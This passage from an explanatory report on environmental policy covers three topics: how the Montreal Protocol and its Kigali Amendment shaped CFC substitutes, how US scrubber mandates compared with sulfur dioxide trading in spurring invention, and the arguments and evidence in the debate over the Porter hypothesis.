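Her counts also include any patent that mentions a substitute. Some of those patents surely describe new uses for a chemical the industry had already settled on, rather than work on the chemical itself. This matters less for CFCs than it would elsewhere, because most of the work of replacing them was fitting known molecules to new uses.

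The two readings are compatible because chemists knew about the molecules before the treaty, and companies did most of the work of making them usable after it. The 1987 target was only mildly technology-forcing, since companies could achieve much of the cut by recycling CFCs and using them more efficiently. The full phase-out required far more, and governments agreed to it once work on the substitutes was under way.

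Dugoua adds this sequence to Barrett's model by letting the cost of further cuts fall as countries make the first ones. In an invented example, the first half of the cuts costs $1 a kilogram and the second half $10, while governments will pay no more than $5, so they can agree only on the first half. If research after that agreement lowers the cost of the second half to $4, they can agree on that too. The patent counts fit this account, but they don't measure how far costs fell or how much that influenced the negotiators in London and Copenhagen.

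### The substitutes that warmed the climate

Companies favoured substitutes that closely resembled CFCs because these required little change to their equipment. Patents for three of them, HFC-134a, HCFC-141b and HCFC-123, grew fastest after the treaty. HCFCs still contain chlorine and do some damage to ozone, so governments later scheduled them for phase-out too. HFCs replaced both CFCs and HCFCs, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

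By 2016 HFC use was growing by 10–15% a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Without limits, annual HFC emissions were likely to rise from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. In October 2016, after seven years of talks, governments meeting in Kigali added HFCs to the treaty. They were the first chemicals on its list that don't deplete ozone. Richer countries must cut production and use by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries must cut by 80% by 2045, and a smaller group by 85% by 2047.

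The treaty never required HFCs. A company could also comply by using ammonia, propane or carbon dioxide as a refrigerant. But the treaty limited damage to ozone and not warming, so it gave companies no reason to prefer a coolant that was better for the climate. The industry's decades of using harmful HFCs under a strict rule look like ossification, but the mistake was in what governments chose to limit, and they corrected it by limiting HFCs too.

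CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, so the replacement has to be judged against them. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports that the treaty has greatly reduced the warming caused by ozone-depleting chemicals, and estimates that the Kigali Amendment will avoid a further 0.3–0.5°C by 2100. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment.

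The correction was slow, however, and remains incomplete. Equipment filled with HFCs will need servicing for years, and some uses, such as fire suppression in aircraft, still lack a fully workable alternative. Campaigners quoted in KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* link fluorinated refrigerants to pollution by PFAS, or "forever chemicals". If governments act on that, the industry may have to change its coolants again.

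### Is the ozone layer recovering?

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Levels of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to their level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full report of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026.

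The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole, however, was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to an unusually strong ring of winds that trapped cold air over Antarctica. A leading American ozone scientist says in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been as high as in 2000. The article gives the 2070s as the expected time of recovery.

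One of the treaty's exceptions is slowing that recovery. Governments exempted ozone-depleting substances that factories use up in making other chemicals, assuming that only 0.5% would escape. The 2022 assessment found larger emissions than expected, and Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that industrial emissions are holding back the ozone layer's return. Similarly, the atmosphere contains more HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reports can explain. In November 2026 governments asked for more scientific analysis of this gap and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily.

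## Did mandated scrubbers or sulfur dioxide trading produce more innovation?

Congress has used both a technology mandate and a market to control sulfur dioxide from American power plants, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two. In the 1970s federal rules limited the sulfur dioxide from each new coal plant, and from 1979 they effectively made every new plant install a scrubber. In 1990 Congress instead capped the industry's total emissions and let plants trade permits. Inventors patented less sulfur-control technology under trading than they had before, although many economists had expected trading to induce more invention.

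Sulfur dioxide irritates the eyes, nose and throat, causes acid rain, and helps form fine particles that researchers link to early deaths. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005), the fullest history of sulfur dioxide control technology, reports that power plants have produced about two-thirds of American emissions since 1970.

### How a scrubber works

When coal burns, its sulfur combines with oxygen and leaves the boiler as sulfur dioxide in the flue gas. In the most common kind of scrubber, the gas passes through a spray of water and ground limestone. The sulfur dioxide dissolves and forms an acid, which the limestone neutralises:

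limestone + sulfur dioxide → calcium sulfite + carbon dioxide

In newer versions, operators also blow air through the liquid, which turns the sulfite into gypsum:

calcium sulfite + oxygen + water → gypsum

These "wet" scrubbers can reliably remove at least 95% of the sulfur dioxide. "Dry" scrubbers spray a mist of lime that dries to a powder as it reacts. They cost considerably less but remove only 80 to 90%.

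London power stations had scrubbers as early as 1926, but American utilities had only three commercial units in 1971. They mostly used tall chimneys to spread the gas over a wider area, cut emissions when the weather trapped pollution, or burned coal with less sulfur. They could also clean coal before burning it, though commercial methods removed less than 30% of the sulfur.

### Three rules for the same gas

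In December 1971 the EPA limited new coal plants to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat in the fuel. A Btu is the heat that warms a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. Plants could use any method to meet the limit, and had to remove between 0% and 85% of the sulfur, depending on the coal.

The law required the EPA to base the 1971 limit on technology that had been "adequately demonstrated", so it was formally a technology-based standard. Utilities sued, arguing that scrubbers didn't meet that test. Lee and colleagues count the limit as technology forcing, which is reasonable for plants burning high-sulfur coal, since they needed scrubbers and almost nobody in the country had run one at full scale.

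After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, the EPA wrote a stricter rule in 1979. A new plant had to remove 90% of its sulfur dioxide and emit less than 1.2 pounds, or remove 70% and emit less than 0.6 pounds (Popp 2001, *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*). The table applies the rules to two kinds of coal.

| | Coal that emits 1.0 lb untreated | Coal that emits 6.0 lb untreated |
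|---|---|---|
| 1971 limit | No treatment needed; emits 1.0 lb | Remove 80%; emits 1.2 lb |
| 1979 rule | Remove 70%; emits 0.3 lb | Remove 90%; emits 0.6 lb |
| 1990 trading program | Hold a permit for each ton emitted | Hold a permit for each ton emitted |

Under the 1979 rule, a plant could emit 1.0 pound if it burned coal that produced 10 pounds and scrubbed out 90%, but not if it burned coal clean enough to produce 1.0 pound without scrubbing. Because a plant needed a scrubber whatever coal it burned, the performance standard had become close to a design standard.

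Legal scholar Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler gave the best-known explanation in their 1981 book *Clean Coal/Dirty Air*. They described a coalition between environmental groups, which wanted strict controls on new plants, and the producers and miners of high-sulfur coal in the East, who feared losing customers to low-sulfur coal from the West. If every new plant needed a scrubber anyway, its owner had less reason to pay extra for low-sulfur coal. Popp likewise reports that the rule was meant to protect the jobs of miners in states with high-sulfur coal.

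The 1990 amendments capped sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants at 8.95 million tons a year, about half their 1980 level. Each allowance permits one ton of emissions, and plants can save unused allowances for later years. From 1995 the 110 dirtiest plants received enough allowances to emit 2.5 pounds per million Btu, based on the fuel they had burned in 1985–87. From 2000 the cap covered nearly all fossil-fuel plants, with allowances for 1.2 pounds per million Btu. According to Popp, Congress also repealed the 90% removal requirement.

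### Why old plants mattered

The 1971 and 1979 rules applied only to new or substantially modified plants. Congress worried that fitting controls to existing plants would cost too much, so it left those plants mainly to the states. Scrubbers do cost more to add to an old plant than to build into a new one. But the exemption let a utility avoid buying a scrubber by keeping an old plant running instead of replacing it.

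Taylor and colleagues blame this incentive for the disappointing demand for scrubbers after 1979. *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues, 2000) reports that even in 1995, only 17% of American coal-fired generating units had one. Federal or state law required most of these scrubbers, and utilities had added just 28 to comply with the trading program.

This is the clearest case of regulation freezing technology in the history of the sulfur rules. Making new plants more expensive made old ones more valuable, and the old ones had the loosest limits. The exemption for old plants caused the problem, not the strictness of the rule. A limit of 1.2 pounds for every plant would have given owners no sulfur-related reason to prefer old ones.

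### Patents under the mandates

Taylor and colleagues studied how the rules affected invention by collecting 2,681 American patents relevant to sulfur dioxide control, filed over more than a century. They searched the patent classes that the examiner responsible for the field said he used to find earlier inventions.

Until the late 1960s, inventors filed no more than four patents a year for sulfur dioxide control technology, although the government had been funding research since 1955. After the 1970 Clean Air Act, they never filed fewer than 76 a year. Federal research spending explains 4% of the variation in the patent counts, while a simple model based on the dates of laws and proposed laws explains 39%. In a smaller set of patents, which Taylor and colleagues selected by keyword and then checked for relevance, laws explain 64%.

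The jump after 1970 is persuasive because it is so large and because research money alone hadn't produced it. The percentages are weaker evidence, because Taylor and colleagues represented each law by a period in which they judged inventors were likely to be responding to it, and a model with well-placed periods will fit almost any series with a few peaks. Patents also understate what the government's research contributed. In 1972 the EPA paid for three prototype scrubbers at the Shawnee power station, run by the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority, and Taylor and colleagues call this test site key to the scrubbers now used around the world.

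Popp (2004) compared the United States, Japan and Germany in *International Innovation and Diffusion of Air Pollution Control Technologies*. He found that inventors, including those in the United States, worked on pollution controls for their home market even when companies abroad had already done a great deal of such work.

The 1979 rule changed what inventors worked on. Patenting of methods for cleaning coal before burning it had grown quickly in the early 1970s, when a new plant could meet the limit with cleaner coal. It fell steeply after 1979, because these methods removed less than 30% of the sulfur and the rule required at least 70%. Engineers put more work into dry scrubbers, which could meet the 70% requirement for low-sulfur coal. Coal cleaning might have improved with more research, but patenting didn't recover after 1990, when plants could again choose their own method. That suggests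 inventors no longer saw much promise in it, or that the people who knew the field had moved on.

### Cheaper scrubbers, or just better operators?

Early scrubbers were hard to run because solids formed inside them and blocked the pipes, sometimes within days. Crews had to clear the blockages with shovels, jackhammers or dynamite. In the late 1970s a typical utility had its boiler crew run the scrubber under a mechanical engineer. By the 1980s many utilities had hired chemical engineers or trained specialists.

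Taylor and colleagues measured the effect of this experience at 88 plants that had each run wet limestone scrubbers for at least 12 years. Each time the total electricity generated with these scrubbers doubled, operating and maintenance costs fell to 83% of their previous level. Three doublings would reduce them to about 57% of the original. Costs fall with experience at a similar rate in other industries, most of them without government creating the demand.

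The cost of building a scrubber also halved over about 20 years, for a standard plant burning the same coal and removing 90% of the sulfur dioxide. Most of that fall came before 1990. The best new wet scrubbers were already removing 95% by 1989.

By contrast, Popp reports that the economist Allen Bellas found no significant evidence of technological change in scrubbers that utilities had installed by 1992. Part of the disagreement may come from the data. Taylor and colleagues took their construction costs from engineering projections, which can fall as designers become more confident even if actual costs don't. Their learning curve also doesn't depend on newer scrubbers being better designed, since operators can get better at running an old one.

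Popp also questions Bellas's method, which used the passage of time to represent technology and so assumed that technology improves at a steady rate. Popp counted patents instead and found that those from before 1990 lowered operating costs. Four years after it was granted, an average patent saved about $4,000 a year per scrubber, in 1982 dollars. That is small compared with the average running cost of $3.05 million, but inventors were obtaining more than 70 patents a year. If every scrubber in his sample benefited, one patent would be worth about $6 million over the scrubbers' lives, roughly four times the average research spending behind an American patent. On this evidence, the mandates induced useful research on cutting costs, even if the improvement is hard to see in a simple time trend, as Bellas found.

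### What trading rewarded

The 1979 rule gave plants a reason to make scrubbing cheaper but, unlike trading, no reason to make it more thorough. A hypothetical plant of about 500 megawatts burns 30 trillion Btu a year of the 6-pound coal in the table. It would emit 90,000 tons of sulfur dioxide a year without a scrubber, 9,000 with a 90% scrubber and 4,500 with a 95% scrubber. Choosing the better scrubber would free 4,500 allowances a year under trading, worth $450,000 at $100 each, but would earn the owner nothing under the 1979 rule.

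Popp found the difference in data on 180 scrubbers.

| Rule that applied to the plant | Scrubbers | Remove exactly 90% | Remove at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (construction began before August 1971) | 33 | 6% | 6% |
| 1971 limit | 80 | 29% | 8% |
| 1979 rule | 41 | 44% | 17% |
| Neither, and started up in 1990 or later | 26 | 12% | 73% |

To test whether new inventions were responsible, he built a measure of the knowledge available in each year. It adds up all earlier patents, giving each a weight that depends on *s*, the number of years since it was granted:

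weight = e^(−0.1 × *s*) × (1 − e^(−0.25 × (*s* + 1)))

In Popp's measure of available knowledge, a patent counts for less as it becomes obsolete and for more as its idea spreads, so it counts most after four years. Popp then related each scrubber's removal rate to the knowledge available when it was installed, controlling for the rules and the price of low-sulfur coal. A typical year's patents from the 1990s raised the removal rate by about 1.6 percentage points, while patents from before 1990 had no detectable effect.

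Popp concludes that trading produced fewer inventions, but ones that were better for the environment. It is less clear that invention is what improved scrubbers. His test replaced the actual stock of knowledge with a predicted one, calculated for the 1990s from coal prices, allowance prices and a time trend. That prediction probably rises fairly steadily through the decade, so anything else that improved scrubbers after 1990 could be mistaken for the effect of new patents.

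The table also shows that seven of the scrubbers under the 1979 rule already removed at least 95%, and Taylor and colleagues found that the best new scrubbers had reached that level by 1989. Together, these findings suggest that trading mainly gave utilities a reason to order a better product that suppliers could already build. To check whether older inventions had just been slow to spread, Popp let patents reach their full effect after 17 years, and the older ones still made almost no difference. But that check uses the same kind of predicted stock. Congress had also offered extra allowances to firms whose equipment removed at least 90%, so the market price wasn't the only reward.

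### Why did patenting fall?

Low allowance prices are the most likely reason inventors lost interest. Analysts had expected allowances to sell for $250 to $350 in the program's first phase and over $500 in the second, but by the late 1990s they cost around $100. At an existing plant the same size as the one in the example, burning the 1.0-pound coal untreated, a scrubber that removed 90% of the sulfur dioxide would free 13,500 allowances a year. These would bring in $6.75 million at $500 each but only $1.35 million at $100, less than half of what an average scrubber costs to run.

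*Innovation Under Cap-and-Trade Programs* (Taylor, 2012) examines the fall in patenting, using both the sulfur market and a market for nitrogen oxides in the north-eastern states. According to a summary by Berkeley Lab, where Taylor worked, patenting peaked before the two programs and then dropped to levels not seen since national regulation began in 1970. Companies found cheaper ways to comply than anyone had predicted and saved up a large stock of unused allowances, so allowance prices looked likely to stay low for years. Many plant owners cancelled investments in cleaner technology, and the firms developing it could expect less return on their research.

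Patenting fell for technologies with a wide range of costs and technical characteristics, according to Taylor's abstract, quoted in Legal Planet's *Pollution markets haven't stimulated innovation* (2012). That makes it less likely that inventors had merely turned from scrubbers to other methods, a shift that a count of scrubber patents would miss. Dry scrubbers also did poorly. In the 1980s their makers had expected Congress to require moderate cuts at every old plant, which would have suited a cheap device. Under trading, utilities found it cheaper to burn low-sulfur coal at many plants and install very effective wet scrubbers at a few.

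The legal scholar David Driesen, whose argument Taylor and colleagues summarise, thinks this weakness is built into trading. A plant that can cut emissions cheaply earns money by cutting more than its share, but every allowance it sells lets another plant cut less. Under an emission limit, every plant has to meet the standard. Driesen is right that trading doesn't increase the total cut, which the cap fixes. But that doesn't show that trading must produce less invention than a limit, because invention also depends on how tight the cap is and how much a successful inventor can earn.

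The sulfur cap turned out to be loose, because companies could meet it for less than Congress had expected. New medical evidence also made deeper cuts look more valuable, but the low price didn't lead the government to tighten the cap. Burtraw and Keyes, in *Recognizing gravity as a strong force in atmosphere emissions markets*, report that prices in emissions markets are persistently lower than expected and often fall over time. A government that wants a trading program to force technology therefore has to plan for prices below its predictions, for example by reducing the cap when that happens.

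### How much did trading save?

In 1997 EPA Administrator Carol Browner pointed out that industry had predicted allowances would cost $1,500, but they were selling for less than $100. Carlson and colleagues object that such comparisons show only that the predictions were too high, not that trading brought costs down.

They estimated the cost of cutting emissions at 734 generating units that could switch between high- and low-sulfur coal, using data from 1985 to 1994. For a typical unit in the program's first phase, the cost of removing another ton fell by about $250 over the decade to 1995. Lower fuel prices accounted for about $200 of that, and technical improvements for the other $50.

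Railway deregulation caused much of the change in fuel prices. Most low-sulfur coal comes from parts of the western United States far from most power plants, so freight makes up much of what a utility pays for it. Deregulation lowered freight costs, and by 1994 low-sulfur coal cost less than high-sulfur coal for a quarter of the units in the study. Some utilities would have switched without any sulfur rule. Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that the program may have sped up the fall in coal prices by giving utilities another reason to buy western coal, but deregulation wasn't part of the Clean Air Act.

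They then projected what it would cost to meet the cap in 2010 under different rules:

| Way of meeting the same cap | Extra cost per year compared with trading (1995 dollars) |
|---|---|
| The same emission rate for every plant, by any method | $784 million |
| Forced scrubbing | Almost $1.6 billion |

About half of the saving over forced scrubbing therefore comes from letting plants choose their method, which a plain emission limit would also do, and the other half comes from letting them trade. Cheap low-sulfur coal reduced the gains from trading, because when every plant can buy clean coal cheaply, moving the cuts to the lowest-cost plants saves less.

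These are projections, and Carlson and colleagues had to leave out about a quarter of their observations because the plants weren't buying the cheapest suitable coal. The industry spent $280 million more in 1995 and $339 million more in 1996 than the same cuts would have cost by the cheapest method, so it missed most of the potential savings from trading in those years. Some state regulators had encouraged the extra spending by approving the cost of scrubbers in advance, to protect local miners, while leaving utilities unsure whether they could recover the cost of other methods from customers.

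### Devices, operation and fuel

The mandates did more than trading to develop the scrubber itself. The number of suppliers rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s, and most of the patenting and the fall in construction costs came before trading began. The mandates also gave operators years of practice, which a research program couldn't have provided. Trading did more to get utilities to buy highly effective scrubbers, but only at the minority of plants where scrubbing made sense.

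Fuel switching also involved innovation, but counts of scrubber patents capture little of it. Boilers designed for eastern coal don't necessarily run well on western coal, and part of the $50-a-ton technical improvement came from engineers learning to burn low-sulfur coal in existing units. Popp cites an estimate that plants achieved about 55% of their 1995 cuts by changing fuel and 45% by scrubbing. A rule that forced every plant to scrub would have given plants no reason to do this work. But Carlson and colleagues date much of the progress to the decade before 1995, so trading can't explain all of it. Old plants were already free to switch fuels, because state limits set an emission rate and didn't require a particular device.

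Because the mandates came first, we can't tell which policy produced more innovation. By the time trading began, 20 years of mandates had produced a mature scrubber, and the railways had made western coal a cheap and good substitute. Calel (2018), in *Adopt or Innovate*, argues that the state of the technology at the start probably explains why early trading programs spread existing equipment and led to so little invention. If Congress had set a tight cap in 1971, when the country had three commercial scrubbers and western coal was expensive to ship, high allowance prices might have attracted as many inventors as the mandates did.

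The fall in patenting after 1990 is some evidence against the narrow version of the Porter hypothesis, that flexible rules induce more innovation than prescriptive ones. It doesn't refute it, because the 1990 program was not only more flexible than the 1979 rule but also much easier to meet with what was already on the market. The 1971 limit, by contrast, was flexible but set at a level that high-sulfur plants couldn't yet reliably meet, and inventors worked on both scrubbers and coal cleaning while it applied.

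## Why would a firm need a rule to make a profitable improvement?

Scrubbers cost power companies money, but Michael Porter thought that cutting pollution could often save a company money. In a 1991 essay he wrote that strict environmental rules don't inevitably hurt companies' ability to compete with their rivals, and often improve it. Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2011), in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, report that virtually all economists had until then believed the opposite, because a firm that has to cut pollution has fewer options than before. But the argument that pollution controls can lead businesses to reduce waste dates back to the 1800s, according to the published version of that review (Ambec 2013).

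### Porter's argument

In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995), Porter and van der Linde start from the idea that pollution is usually waste. A company that pollutes has paid for material or energy and then thrown part of it away, so a cleaner process should often cost less.

Porter and van der Linde give the example of the Robbins Company, a jewellery maker in Massachusetts that faced closure for violating its discharge permits. It could have built a treatment plant for about $500,000, but instead it spent $220,000 on a system that purifies and reuses the water from its plating line. The system saved more than $115,000 a year, and the purer water gave better plating with fewer rejects. When CFCs were being phased out, scientists at the electronics company Raytheon first thought they couldn't clean circuit boards without them, but they found a reusable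 cleaner that cost less to use and improved the average quality of the boards. Porter and van der Linde call such savings "innovation offsets".

Some pollutants can be described as waste more accurately than others. The description fits the unburned fuel in car exhaust, but not nitrogen oxides, which come from thorough combustion, or sulfur dioxide, which comes from an impurity in coal that the power company never wanted. When the economist Richard Schmalensee raised the problem of nitrogen oxides, Porter and van der Linde replied that this was surely an anomaly. The anomaly is a large one, because two of the best-known technology-forcing rules targeted nitrogen oxides and sulfur dioxide.

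Porter and van der Linde argue that managers miss cleaner processes that would save money because they have limited attention and rarely direct it at waste, and that a rule makes them look. For example, one large chemical producer thought it had 40 waste streams until an audit found 497. They also cite the EPA's Green Lights program, in which companies agreed to review their use of electricity and received advice in return. Nearly 80% of the lighting projects they reported paid for themselves within two years. Because the program was voluntary, it is better evidence for giving companies information than for binding them.

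Regulation can also make the return on research more certain. Suppose a company could spend $3 million now on research that would save it $5 million if a strict limit takes effect and nothing if the government drops the limit. The research is worth doing only if the company thinks the limit has a better than 60% chance of taking effect. Porter and van der Linde therefore want regulators to commit to a standard for, say, five years.

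The last part of Porter and van der Linde's argument is about international trade. A company that has to meet a strict rule before its foreign rivals do can sell what it has learned when other countries follow. Scandinavian paper producers adopted cleaner processes early, and Scandinavian makers of bleaching equipment then gained customers abroad. This works only if other countries do follow, and Porter and van der Linde concede that American expertise in cleaning up abandoned waste sites is worth little abroad if nobody else requires comparable cleanups. The Scandinavian export gains they describe also went to the companies that sold the equipment, not to the paper mills that had to buy it.

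They attach conditions to this argument. A rule should set a goal and leave the method to industry, encourage companies to keep improving, and be made through a predictable process. It should also be strict enough to make companies redesign their processes, because they can meet a lax rule by adding a device at the end of the pipe. But a country's standards should be only slightly ahead of those its foreign competitors will face.

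Porter and van der Linde didn't endorse every technology-forcing rule. They list catalysts and scrubbers among the devices that past regulations wrongly prescribed. This criticism is unfair to the 1970 Clean Air Act, which prescribed no device, but it fits the 1979 sulfur rule quite well.

### The objection that firms would have done it already

In *Tightening Environmental Standards*, a reply to Porter and van der Linde in the same issue of the journal, Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) argued that a rule can pay for itself only in special cases, because a firm that could profit from a cleaner process would already be using it. Economists make the same point when they say that nobody finds a $10 bill on the ground, because someone would already have picked it up.

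The central step takes a few lines. Let *X* be everything a firm could do, including every research project it could start. Let *R* be the part of *X* that remains legal under a rule. The firm picks whatever earns it the most, and everything in *R* was already in *X*, so:

highest profit in *R* ≤ highest profit in *X*

A stricter rule makes *R* smaller. It can reduce the firm's highest profit or leave it unchanged, but it can't raise it.

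In an invented example, a factory would have to spend $10 million to meet a new rule with existing equipment. If it spends $3 million on research, it can then comply for $5 million. In the last column, the new process also saves $9 million worth of raw material.

| What the factory does | Net cost | Net cost if the process also saves material |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps polluting, which the rule forbids | 0 | 0 |
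| Complies with existing equipment | $10 million | $10 million |
| Does the research and uses the new process | $8 million | A gain of $1 million |

Without the savings on material, the factory would keep polluting if no rule prevented it. The rule induces it to do the research, because $8 million is less than $10 million, but the factory is still $8 million worse off than with no rule. If the research does save material, it is profitable and the factory would do it without the rule. A firm that always picks its best option will therefore never make an improvement that is both profitable in itself and due to the rule.

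Some of Porter and van der Linde's success stories look more like the middle column than the last one. At one plant, 3M spent $60,000 to switch from a solvent to water for coating tablets. The change saved $15,000 a year in solvent, but most of the benefit came from no longer needing $180,000 of pollution control equipment.

Palmer and colleagues also contacted companies, including some that Porter and van der Linde had used as examples. Shaw and Stroup, who agree with the critics, report in *Do Environmental Regulations Increase Economic Efficiency?* that every official described environmental regulation as a significant net cost. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, the critics compared $102 billion of nationwide spending on pollution control in 1992 with less than $2 billion in offsetting savings. Porter and van der Linde, who think many firms don't even track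 their environmental spending carefully, could answer that companies don't record most of the savings.

Their other answer, that industry tends to exaggerate costs in advance, is weaker, because a cost that is lower than predicted is still a cost. Lee Iacocca, then a vice president of Ford, warned that the 1970 Act would stop American car production after 1 January 1975. One study of the pulp and paper industry put the actual cost of compliance at $4.00 to $5.50 a ton, compared with the industry's prediction of $16.40.

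### Managers who miss or postpone savings

The inequality compares the firm's best choices with and without the rule, so it doesn't apply to a firm that was choosing badly. If nobody at the factory had ever looked into the process that saves material, the rule could raise the factory's profit by $1 million.

Ambec and colleagues survey several models of how a rule could raise a firm's profits. In one, by Ambec and Barla, the manager puts too much weight on the present. Research costs money now and pays off later, so each year the manager decides to start next year. A rule with a deadline ends the delay, and the firm earns more. In another model by the same economists, managers know the true cost of a new process but the head of the firm doesn't. The managers exaggerate the cost and keep the difference for themselves. Regulation reduces how much they can keep, and the firm profits if it saves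 more than it spends on complying.

An earlier critique, Resources for the Future's *Environmental Policy as Industrial Policy*, accepts that companies miss good investments but doubts that they do so systematically. Looking for savings costs money, and a sensible firm stops when it expects further searching to cost more than it will save. An improvement that seems obvious afterwards may not have been worth searching for. Brookings' *More on Negative Costs of Reducing Greenhouse Gases* criticizes a report by the consultancy McKinsey for the same reason. The report found that some cuts in emissions would save money, but it left out what companies would have to pay to learn about them. In Green Lights, the EPA supplied the advice, so companies didn't bear the whole cost of the search.

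Collections of success stories can't settle this, because they leave out the searches that found no profitable improvement. Porter and van der Linde rely on a survey of 29 chemical plants in which only one of 181 waste-reduction projects raised costs. But a plant that studies a change and finds it unprofitable usually doesn't make it, so such a survey would contain few failures even if profitable changes were rare. The plants also cited waste disposal costs as their motive more often than they cited regulation.

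Resources for the Future adds that if companies can't spot profitable technology, government officials probably can't either. That is a good argument against a rule that prescribes a device. It matters less for a rule that sets a required result, because the regulator doesn't need to know where the savings are and the firm, which knows its own plant, has to search for them.

Limited attention also creates a problem for Porter's argument, because a manager who spends time on reducing waste has less time for customers or new products. Porter and van der Linde reply that companies had looked so little for ways to cut pollution that the returns to looking were still high. This may well have been true in 1995, but those returns fall as more rules make companies look.

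### When profit depends on what rivals do

The inequality also assumes that the rule changes only the firm's own options. In practice the rule also binds the firm's competitors, who may act differently as a result. The firm's highest possible profit can then be larger under the rule, even if it was already making the most profitable choice before.

One reason is that knowledge spills over to rivals. Suppose each of two firms could spend $3 million on research that would save it $2 million and, once copied, save its rival $2 million too. A firm that does the research alone loses $1 million, so neither does it. If both do it, each spends $3 million, saves $4 million and gains $1 million. Ambec and colleagues describe models by Mohr, and by Mohr and Saha, in which a rule moves an industry from the worse outcome to the better one.

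But spillovers can also make the rule fail. In the earlier example, the factory that develops the new process pays $8 million in all, while a rival that waits and copies it for free pays $5 million. If every firm waits, nobody does the research before the deadline. An outside supplier with a patent avoids the problem, which may be partly why suppliers did so much of the work on catalytic converters.

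Firms can also be stuck when no new research is needed. Newswise (2001) describes research on technology that already exists but whose effect on production is unknown. The first company to adopt it would bear the whole cost, so a company may hold back even when adoption would raise profits across the industry. Carmakers and oil refiners faced a similar problem with the catalytic converter and lead-free petrol. Neither industry had much reason to move first, but the government could get both to move at once.

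In the strategic trade argument, as Resources for the Future describes it, a strict rule commits domestic firms to research that lowers their costs. Foreign rivals see this and plan to produce less, which leaves more of the market to the domestic firms. Without the rule, the domestic firms might not convince their rivals that they would do the research.

In theory, a rule can raise domestic firms' profits, but only under certain conditions. Cleaner production must also be cheaper, and the saving must exceed the short-term cost of the rule. The argument also assumes that firms choose how much to produce and accept the resulting price, and the conclusion changes if they set prices instead. Even when the argument holds, domestic firms gain at the expense of foreign ones. A government that wants this outcome could subsidise research directly.

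Resources for the Future observes that if strict rules made companies more competitive, companies would ask for them more often. DuPont's eventual support for phasing out CFCs is a partial exception. But a company may ask for a rule for reasons unrelated to innovation. Shaw and Stroup give the example of the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which logs mainly on its own land. When the government restricted logging in public forests to protect the spotted owl, timber prices rose and Weyerhaeuser benefited without innovating. So a rule that raises one firm's profit isn't necessarily evidence for the Porter hypothesis.

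### Three versions of the hypothesis

In 1997 Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer, a critic of the Porter hypothesis, divided it into versions that researchers could test separately. The weak version is that regulation induces some innovation. The narrow version is that flexible rules induce more of it than prescriptive ones. The strong version is that the gains from innovation exceed the costs of complying.

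In the middle column of the example, the weak version holds because the factory does research that it wouldn't have done without the rule. The strong version fails because the factory is $8 million worse off. The research offsets $2 million of the original $10 million, which is enough for Porter and van der Linde's more cautious claim that innovation may "partially" offset the cost. The narrow version also holds, because a rule prescribing the existing equipment would have made the new process illegal and the research worthless.

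The weak version can hold without careless managers or foreign rivals, but it isn't guaranteed. If the factory responded to the rule by halving its output, research might save it only $2.5 million in compliance costs, less than the $3 million the research would cost. Ambec and colleagues cite a similar argument by Gans about limits on carbon emissions. The think tank ITIF (2011) points out that compliance can take money away from research, and that firms sometimes respond to a rule by inventing ways around it, as carmakers did with the European emissions test.

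The weak version matters most to the question of whether binding rules freeze technology. If it is true, at least some binding rules give firms a reason to look for a better technique, which the ossification argument denies. It doesn't settle what happens after firms find one. The factory can gain by complying for less than $5 million, but it gains nothing by polluting less than the limit allows. Porter and van der Linde themselves write that emission limits "tend to freeze a status quo until new regulations appear". This is true of how much firms emit but overstates the effect on technique, since utilities kept finding cheaper ways to run scrubbers even while the rule gave them no reason to remove more than 90% of the sulfur dioxide.

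The narrow version and the ossification argument both imply that prescriptive rules discourage invention, but the narrow version attributes this to how regulators write the rules rather than to the rules being binding. The narrow version is also easy to misuse. If researchers count every rule that fails to induce innovation as badly designed, no evidence could count against Porter. To avoid this, they have to decide which rules are flexible before they look at the results.

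Supporters of a rule can answer the ossification argument without the strong version of Porter's hypothesis. A factory that ends up $8 million worse off has still developed a new process, so a critic who shows that a rule cost companies money hasn't shown that it froze their technology. Whether the rule was worth $8 million depends on what cleaner air is worth to the people who breathe it, which is how Palmer and colleagues would judge any regulation. Supporters who also promise companies a profit have a much harder claim to prove. In *Importance Of Business Dynamics*, Rejeski gave up hope that anyone would prove Porter's hypothesis unequivocally, after following the debate through hundreds of journal pages.

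## What does the evidence on the Porter hypothesis show?

Economists have published well over a hundred statistical tests of the Porter hypothesis. Most tests of the weak version find that environmental rules lead to some innovation. Researchers disagree about whether flexible rules lead to more innovation than prescriptive ones. A study of nearly 1.2 million plant records found that air quality rules made American factories less productive. The results often conflict because researchers measure strictness and innovation in different ways.

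### Research spending and patents

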